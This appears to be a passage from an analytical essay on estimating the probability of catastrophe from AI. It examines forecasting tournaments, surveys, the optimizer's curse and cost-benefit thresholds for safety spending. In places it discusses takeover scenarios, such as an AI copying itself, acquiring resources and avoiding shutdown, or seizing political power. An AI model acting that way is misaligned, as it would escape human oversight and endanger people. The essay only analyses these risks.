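Hanania does not claim that the risk is near zero. He reduces his 12% to 4% by allowing a 40% chance that nothing can prevent the catastrophe and a 40% chance that politics will block a solution. His P(doom) is still 12%, because the 4% covers only a catastrophe that people could prevent. His broader argument is about the burden of proof. He thinks people may dismiss elaborate stories about AI as forecasts without showing exactly where each one goes wrong, just as they can with most science fiction. This is a good reason to doubt any one story, but his own list shows how hard it is to get from many moderate doubts to a tiny probability.

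### The optimizer's curse

Estimates of AI risk might also be too high because of how AI came to people's attention. Suppose someone estimates the danger from many threats, makes large errors in both directions, and concentrates on the threat with the highest estimate. A threat she has overestimated is more likely to rank first than one she has underestimated, so the highest estimate will usually be too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

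In 2026 a blogger simulated this effect for threats to humanity. The simulation gives each of 100 threats a true probability of causing extinction, with a minimum of one in ten million. The probabilities follow a power law, so a tenth of the threats above any given probability are also above ten times that probability. The simulation then multiplies each true probability by a random error to get an estimate, and selects the threat with the highest estimate. The error is within a factor of 100 in either direction about 68% of the time. Over several thousand runs, the selected threat typically had an estimated probability of about 1% and a true probability of about one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of more than 50,000.

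The result depends heavily on the number of threats and the size of the errors. The median overestimate was a factor of about 1,000 with only 10 threats and about a million with 1,000 threats. Making the typical error ten times larger made the overestimate about 100 times larger. Even an optimist who underestimated threats by an average factor of 1,000 still overestimated the top threat about tenfold. The overestimate disappeared only when few threats were combined with smaller errors, a strong optimistic bias and much bigger real differences between threats.

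The errors favour speculative threats most. In another version, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for the well-understood half of the threats and by a factor of 100 for the speculative half. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. The same effect could push AI above nuclear war or asteroids in a ranking.

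The power law is the weakest assumption, as the blogger admits. Earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but comparing small earthquakes with large ones is very different from comparing nuclear war with AI. With these settings, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so the rarity of serious threats is built into the simulation. The blogger also chose the scale so that the top estimates would look like published ones.

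The median is also the wrong figure for someone correcting her own estimate. On the simulation's assumptions, a threat estimated at 1% has a median true probability of about one in three million, but a few such threats are dangerous enough to bring the average to about one in 80,000. Her credence should equal the average, just as an insurer charges for the average risk of fire. She should therefore divide her 1% by about 800, which is still a huge correction but far smaller than dividing by 50,000.

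One objection is that it seems strange to lower an estimate without learning anything new about the threat. The blogger replies that coming first in the ranking is itself new information, just as winning is for a bidder at an auction. Another objection is that someone who has only thought about AI hasn't ranked anything. The blogger replies that people probably ask her about AI because others ranked it highly, and she may share their mistakes.

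It is harder to explain why different groups keep ranking AI, nuclear war and biological threats near the top, since independent random errors would usually put a different threat first each time. The blogger replies that the groups influenced one another. This may be true of writers in the same movement, but it is less convincing for researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on AI for decades before he became alarmed. The optimizer's curse is a good reason to lower an estimate that comes mostly from intuition, but it can't establish how far to lower it, because that depends on how common serious threats are.

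### Are near-zero figures overconfident?

In the dialogue *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, one speaker objects even to figures between 0.1% and 1%. He accepts that very low probabilities can be right if his reasoning is sound and he hasn't missed anything important. But once he allows for the chance that he has missed something, he finds it hard to go that low for a unique event that may be decades away. He says that probabilities below 1% are in the range he gives to conspiracy theories and to the possibility that he is secretly mentally ill.

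The other speaker trusts forecasters with good records to turn vague considerations into numbers, and trusts past trends more. The first replies that nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the past power of chemical explosives. The second speaker says explosives were the only clear break among roughly 35 technologies whose history the research group AI Impacts had studied. That would put the rate of sudden breaks at about 3%, far above one in a million. A sudden jump in AI's abilities might not end in catastrophe, so 3% is not an estimate of P(doom). But it does suggest that a sceptic can't justify one in a million just by trusting that progress will be smooth.

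Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, agrees with LeCun that such numbers are wild guesses, according to Axios. This should make people less confident in very low figures as well as in high ones. Someone who has no idea of the probability has no grounds for saying it is one in 10,000.

One reason for optimism that could fail in this way is that any sufficiently intelligent AI might discover an objective morality and follow it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström is sceptical of this idea but does not rule it out. He warns readers not to assume that a "nonzero" risk is a very small one, and estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. A reader who finds objective morality more plausible would estimate a lower risk, but this reason alone would bring 10% down to about one in 100,000 only if she were 99.99%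 sure that objective morality would restrain AI.

### What would support one in a million

Repeated trials are the most direct evidence that a risk is tiny. If each trial had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, there would be only about a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without one. Cosmic rays have produced far more particle collisions than that without a disaster, but nobody can run millions of trials with superintelligent AI.

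A well-tested theory can justify a probability close to zero without repeated trials. The software engineer Grady Booch has compared P(doom) to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves into one corner. Physicists can calculate that chance from the number of molecules and the laws that govern them. Booch would need a comparably reliable theory of advanced AI to justify the comparison, and no such theory exists.

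Several independent arguments could also support a very low figure. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth. First, they should evaporate almost immediately. Second, any that didn't evaporate should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Third, if black holes neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

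LeCun's reasoning has a similar structure. Koçak and colleagues found three parallel arguments in it for his conclusion that catastrophic risks are manageable. But arguments about AI are likely to share assumptions, such as gradual progress. If there is a 2% chance that one shared assumption is false and all three arguments fail with it, they support a risk of one in a million only if the risk when they fail is below one in 20,000.

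Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents. LeCun's view implies that developers will fix problems faster than new systems create worse ones. If serious incidents became rarer and milder over several generations of increasingly capable AI, that would be evidence for his view. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is early evidence against it, although the repairs that followed are the kind of refinement he expects.

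Probabilities close to zero are easiest to defend for systems that people can already test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Someone could reasonably put the chance that today's models end human civilisation this month at one in a million or less. A similar estimate for the next generation of models would need new evidence, and there is almost none for the systems that people may build by 2070.

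## What do forecasters' numbers show?

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022. Its median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and its median AI expert put it at 3%. People still quote both figures, but participants gave their last answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction, and to encourage accuracy with cash prizes. The 169 participants worked in teams over four stages, explaining their forecasts and revising them after discussion.

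Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for these questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The table shows the median answers for extinction from AI, including those of a separate sample of the public.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
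| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 8 times for 2100. Part of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, while experts gave 9%. When a later survey asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to about 1%. That is still a third of the experts' 3%, so timing doesn't explain the whole gap.

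The estimates also depend on the outcome being forecast. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over five times their figure for extinction. Some participants thought killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. This is a good argument against extinction, but it gives little reason to doubt that humanity could permanently lose power.

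The two groups barely moved towards each other. Participants suggested practical reasons for this. One said that comments on his forecasts often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another found that only about a third of his team joined the discussion. A superforecaster thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions and should have given most of the time to a few central ones about AI. A better format might have produced more agreement, but a later project tried one with little success.

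The experts may not represent their fields. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments that humanity might go extinct. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

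Other surveys have their own selection problems. In 2022 AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, but only 17% of the people contacted replied. A 2021 survey covered 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, a field that people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to enter. Their median was 30%, but for a much broader outcome, in which misaligned AI makes the future drastically less valuable than it could have been.

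Reciprocal scoring appears to favour the superforecasters, but the poor scores of the participants most worried about AI are only weak evidence that they misjudged AI. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities for every kind of extinction, and they may have understood the arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, and anyone who does this will predict the group well if her own view is close to the group's. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which fits this explanation.

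### The disagreement behind the medians

Half of the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI extinction by 2100 gave a probability of 0.38% or less. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest answer in the whole group was about 100 billion times the lowest. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, which seemed extreme among Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have been in the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers.

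In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) counted 7 zeros among 163 forecasts of extinction from AI. The forecasters who gave them may only have been rounding down, as Andreessen may have been with his 0%.

A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Suppose five people put the risk at one in a billion, one in a million, 0.38%, 5% and 20%, while five others all answer between 0.36% and 0.40%, with 0.38% in the middle. Both groups have the same median, but the first group's average is about 5% and the second's is about 0.38%. Everyone in the second group puts the risk near 0.38%, but only one person in the first group does.

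The AI experts' answers were closer together. Most of the 29 gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty, although two went far lower. For extinction by 2030, however, their answers ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. They disagreed more about the near future, contrary to what one might expect. One reason may be that a short deadline makes most answers very small, and few people have practice telling a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event.

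### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

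| Extinction by 2100 | In percentages | In odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, although no evidence about extinction had changed. (Some retellings give the lower median as 1 in 30 million, but that was the answer for AI alone.) In log-odds, the fall is almost 20 bits, much more than the 13.3 bits between the strong optimist's 0.01% and even odds.

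The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell which mattered more. A reader of the announcement suggested separating them by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of being killed by lightning, and another group common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five with a die. Another reader expected the format to matter even without rare examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections.

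An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters would have changed their answers less if asked for odds, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of a thousand, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

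Coming second doesn't make the low answers more trustworthy. A median of 1 in 30 million implies that extinction from AI by 2100 is a hundred times less likely than an individual's death by lightning, and hardly anyone has the evidence to support such a figure. Most respondents probably thought extinction was unlikely but had no definite number in mind, so they took their sense of how small the number should be from the question.

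Repeating a survey in the same format doesn't solve this problem. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction within a hundred years. The agreement could mean that the public believes 5%, or that people tend to write 5% for something alarming but unlikely. Surveys that ask for percentages don't always get similar answers either. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier US survey with a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, over seven times the 2% in the institute's sample.

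Naming AI in a survey question may itself lead more people to call it a threat. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, asked people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities reports that only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. When the pollster YouGov asked about a list of possible causes in 2023, 44% said AI was somewhat or very likely to end the human race. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but many people who call the danger likely when asked about it might never have raised it themselves.

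### Why estimates differ by so much

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives anchoring as one explanation for the spread. Anchoring is the tendency of a guess to stay close to a number the person has just seen. It may have affected the tournament's experts as well as the public. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the published estimates of around 10% as the most extreme respectable view.

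A respected person's estimate can also spread through a community. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses 5% for a new threat. Others adjust their own guesses towards 5%, and newcomers then see many clever people giving that number. If the first guess had been 0.1%, the consensus might have formed around 0.1% instead. Agreement reached this way is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent guesses would be.

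Another problem is that a probability has no natural minimum. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is below twenty billion, because the whole world has fewer people than that, and above a few hundred, because Tanzania is not a tiny state. She has no similar knowledge to help her judge whether an unfamiliar disaster has a chance of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Most models of AI risk multiply several such guesses, which spreads the estimates even further apart.

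Data about smaller disasters are of limited help in estimating the chance of extinction. One example, discussed by titotal, is a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law. Extending the trend to all of humanity gives about a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the extension needs seven more. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven factors of ten, that difference alone could change the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. For AI, there is no good record of small disasters to extend, and any such record would describe systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

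The explanation that matters most for lower bounds is what titotal calls humility bias, the mistake of assuming that an event is fairly likely because you know little about it. Suppose you ask a friend who knows little about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next fifty years. He thinks 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, so he answers 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high.

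The example shows that 5% isn't necessarily a cautious estimate. But it doesn't show that 5% is too high for AI, because we can see the friend's mistake only by comparing the estimate with the geological record. Even someone who knows little about volcanoes should give a giant eruption at Yellowstone a low probability, because she knows that such eruptions are rare. She has no similar record for superhuman AI, and she also has to consider specific arguments that it would be dangerous.

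titotal lists other biases that could push in either direction. Films about killer robots might make a catastrophe seem more likely, while the habit of expecting tomorrow to resemble today would make it seem less so. Researchers who work on AI safety may want to believe that their work is saving humanity. The tournament's results fit the idea that people have a general attitude to danger, since those who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases.

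titotal concludes that the estimates are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. For a single number from a survey, this is often right. But people's explanations of their numbers can be informative, and the institute's next project concentrated on them.

### Sceptics and worriers work together

The following spring, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

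The sceptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics were responsible for at most part of the worried group's small drop. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

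Both groups could summarise each other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well. They also gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The median sceptic gave 90%, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that long theoretical arguments were useful for forecasting. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

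This disagreement matters for the argument from survival stories because that argument is theoretical and has several steps. A sceptic of this kind could accept the arithmetic and still give the result little weight, because she wants a demonstration. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would become more worried, and if not, the worried group would become less worried.

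Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. They illustrate how informative the better questions were for an individual with a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. Her estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Such evidence would change her estimate several-fold but leave it far below the worried group's. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics asked for, although an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown would be a stronger one.

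### What the sceptics' 0.12% leaves out

People often quote the 0.12% as the superforecasters' P(doom), but one participant has warned against this. He said many of the sceptics expected AI to be enormously important but thought extinction was unlikely. His own P(doom) was 20% to 30%, though he put literal extinction below 5%. He guessed that the sceptics would give higher figures today, because the project took place just after GPT-4's release.

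His description is slightly too narrow, because the question also covered a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It defined such a collapse as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. If AI seized all political power but left a hundred million people alive in comfort, that would not be an existential catastrophe under the question's definition, though it probably would be under the broader one, which includes lasting disempowerment.

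The sceptics' answers were very different when the question covered a longer period and more outcomes. Their median probability was 30% for at least one of three bad outcomes in the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a misaligned AI halving the population, or AI reducing people's average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The worried group's median was 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

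If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times their 0.12%. They must therefore have expected most of the danger to come later or most of the bad outcomes to stop short of extinction and collapse. Many of them did not find their own figures reassuring. One wrote that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found a similar division into two broad camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence.

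Some experts may be unconcerned because they don't know the vocabulary, but perhaps only people who are already worried learn it. The sceptics in the institute's project had spent weeks studying the arguments and still gave a median of 0.12%. Teaching researchers the terms would probably improve debates without producing agreement. 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the tool camp was not indifferent to safety as a whole.

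### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 9.7%.

On each of the four tests, the experts' probability was between 2 and 4 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent. The results all had a common cause, the rapid improvement of AI, so the combined evidence is much weaker. They also concern how capable AI would become, which only partly determines how dangerous it would be.

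On other questions, forecasters expected change to come faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A complacent forecaster would look good for the same reason. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 94% chance that three years will pass without one. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% will outperform one who says 2%.

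The institute found no meaningful link between the experts' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. Among the public, however, people with more accurate short-range forecasts tended to give lower figures for long-range risks. This may be because careful people see good reasons for optimism, or because careless people write larger numbers. Either way, the accuracy scores don't show whether the tournament's 0.38% or its 3% is the better estimate.

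More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress. These projects may show who understands the pace of AI development, but they will provide much less evidence about the last step, from very powerful AI to catastrophe, where the sceptics and the worried group disagreed most.

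### Can a survey supply a lower bound?

A survey can limit how low a reader's own probability estimate should be, if she thinks the respondents might know something she doesn't. It does not give a logical lower bound, because respondents can write any number, and seven of them wrote zero.

Suppose a sceptic's own arguments lead her to an estimate of 0.01%, but she admits a 10% chance that the tournament's experts judged better, in which case she should accept their 3%. Her estimate should then be at least 0.1 × 3%, or 0.3%. To stay at 0.01%, she has to put the chance that the experts are right below one in 300. The lower bound from the possibility of a hard world used the same reasoning, but it relied on a theory about AI instead of trust in other people.

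She has some good reasons to put less than 10% trust in the experts. Many came from one movement, they had seen the same published estimates, and they answered in percentages. If asking for odds instead would have lowered their median a thousandfold, 10% trust would support a minimum of only three in a million. Still, one in 300 is very little trust to place in people who were about as accurate as the superforecasters on the questions resolved so far.

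Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has a harder task, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 3,800 times her figure. She can allow at most a one-in-3,800 chance that she should defer to them. Many superforecasters gave similarly tiny answers, but this helps her only if she can explain why she trusts them and almost none of the others.

The same surveys make it hard to claim that no reasonable estimate for this century is below 5%. The superforecasters' median was less than a tenth of that, and the sceptics who studied the arguments for 80 hours ended at 0.12%. These forecasters may be wrong, but anyone who calls their figures indefensible should be able to identify the mistake. Over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, 5% looks much less controversial. The sceptics' 30% for the first thousand years covers milder outcomes as well as extinction,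 so it doesn't establish 5% for the destruction of humanity. But it would imply 5% if just a sixth of it came from outcomes that severe.

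## When is a small lower bound worth acting on?

A lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe settles a decision only if it reaches the probability at which the decision would change. If a government would restrict AI at a risk of 10% or more, a lower bound of 2% is not enough to determine whether it should. The same 2% might be more than enough to justify paying for safety research, because each decision has its own threshold.

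In *p(doom)* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes the approach of Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on estimates of AI risk. Englander would first find the thresholds at which a decision would change, then start with a rough estimate of the probability. If a government would do the same thing at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, a more precise estimate is a waste of effort.

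### A worked example

Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, however large that risk is. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and that society is willing to pay up to $1 million to prevent one death. The calculation ignores future generations.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Deaths the programme prevents | Cost per death prevented |
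|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 800 | $125 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million | $2,500 |

The programme is worth its cost if the risk is at least 0.0125%. A risk of 0.01% is slightly too low to justify it, while 1% is far more than enough. A society willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death would have a threshold ten times lower.

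The size of the risk matters here only because the programme removes a fixed share of it. In general, a precaution is worth its cost if:

fall in probability > cost / (number of people × value of preventing one death)

With these figures, a $100 billion programme has to lower the probability by at least 0.00125 percentage points to pass the test. Lowering the risk from 5% to 4.9999% would fail, because it would prevent only 8,000 expected deaths, at $12.5 million each. Halving a risk of 0.01% at the same cost would pass, because it would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, at $250,000 each.

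A lower bound on the risk therefore can't justify a precaution without an estimate of how much the precaution would help. An upper bound can sometimes show by itself that a precaution isn't worth its cost, because no precaution can remove more risk than there is. If the risk is at most 0.0001%, even removing all of it would not be worth $100 billion on these assumptions.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on such probabilities, discussed below, points out that the probability of extinction would be close to zero if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, but they would still have to deflect it.

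Survival stories give one way to estimate the benefit. The risk is the product of the safeguards' chances of failure, so cutting any one of those chances by a tenth cuts the whole risk by a tenth, if the others stay the same. The moderate optimist could achieve this by raising oversight's chance of success from 50% to 55%, which would lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. The strong optimist could achieve it by raising oversight's chance of success from 90% to 91%, but her risk would fall by only 0.001 percentage points.

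Counting future generations changes the comparison. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examines a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv, whatever r is, so halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel out. If only present lives count, the length of the future no longer matters, and halving the 20% risk is worth ten times as much as halving the 2% risk.

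### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators can also ask whether a risk is low enough for a company to impose on the public. Dario Amodei compared frontier AI models to aeroplanes when he called for mandatory testing in June 2026, according to Public TV.

The comparison requires a limit, such as the one Ord and colleagues used for the Large Hadron Collider, where they assumed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, that means a probability of at most one in eight million. A risk of 0.0001% is eight times that limit, although removing it would not be worth $100 billion in the worked example. These conclusions can both be right, because it may be wrong for a company to create a risk even if taxpayers should not spend that much to reduce it.

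Limits on the danger to one person are harder to apply. Suppose a regulator lets a nuclear plant expose each of its neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, or about 0.0075% over 75 years. A 0.01% probability of AI catastrophe over the same period would be slightly above that limit, and a 1% probability would be more than 130 times the limit.

But the plant endangers a few people at a time, while an AI catastrophe could kill everyone at once. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, points out that a population can recover from separate deaths through new births, but not from extinction. This is a reason to set a stricter limit for AI than for a plant that poses the same danger to each person.

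A licensing rule can also require the developer to show that its system's risk is below the limit. A regulator would then not need any lower bound to refuse permission. Aircraft makers can provide evidence from tests and from many earlier flights. Nobody has comparable evidence for superintelligent AI, so a strict limit would amount to a ban until someone found a way to produce that evidence.

### What Growiec and Prettner would pay

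Growiec and Prettner weigh the danger of AI against its economic benefits. Their scenarios use the four probabilities in the earlier formula, for the arrival of transformative AI (p₁), a takeover (p₂), misalignment (p₃) and a lack of corrigibility (p₄). They found no expert estimates of these four, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the overall estimates well-known people have given.

| Whose total they match | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result |
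|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The calculation for LeCun is:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0000995

This is 0.00995%, which rounds to the stated 0.01%. LeCun himself did not supply the inputs, and other combinations would give the same total.

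Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept for faster growth. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over and remains aligned and corrigible, the economy might grow by 30% a year, but if it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The acceptable risk depends mostly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

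| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(One passage gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table of results and the later discussion both give 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most of the studies they cite support. Welfare then has a maximum, however wealthy people become. If people are already close to that maximum, growth can add very little, so it makes no sense to risk their lives for it.

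The results also depend on how close people are to that maximum today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and their figures fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, which seems far too high. If people start at 100 times the minimum, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28% for θ = 1.5, and about 0.5% instead of 0.001% for θ = 2. For θ = 1.5, a 5% risk of extinction after a takeover would therefore be about 18 times the limit at their starting level, but just within the limit at the lower one. The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but it doesn't provide a reliable threshold.

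Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk. With θ = 1 and the same rates of growth and discounting, people would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The share can be this high because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up for the loss in about seven years. People unsure of that growth would presumably give up less.

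They say that even LeCun's estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption a year. However, this calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, so it uses a risk of about 2% instead of 0.01%. In their LeCun scenario, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. Including that chance lowers the justified sacrifice from about 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, again with 3% discounting and 30% growth.

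For the United States alone, 0.14% of consumption would still be about $27 billion a year at 2023 levels. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has probably risen since then, and the $27 billion figure assumes that the money would remove all of the risk. Even so, their conclusion that society spends too little could hold after the correction, if there are projects that would reduce the risk.

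### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can use past accidents to estimate a driver's risk, but there is no comparable set of events for extinction from AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a similar model of technological progress and government.

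The remaining option is to trust forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you can't tell from a good record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better on a standard measure of accuracy. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, still far more than anyone can answer.

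Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If governments banned the open release of AI models, for example, people who benefit from those models would be worse off, and they would deserve a better explanation than a forecaster's guess. Raising the estimated probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1% could make drastic measures look justified, yet neither estimate rests on a sound method. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

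This is a sensible place to start, because such policies don't require the lower bound to exceed any threshold. The disagreement is about costly precautions that make sense only if the risk is substantial.

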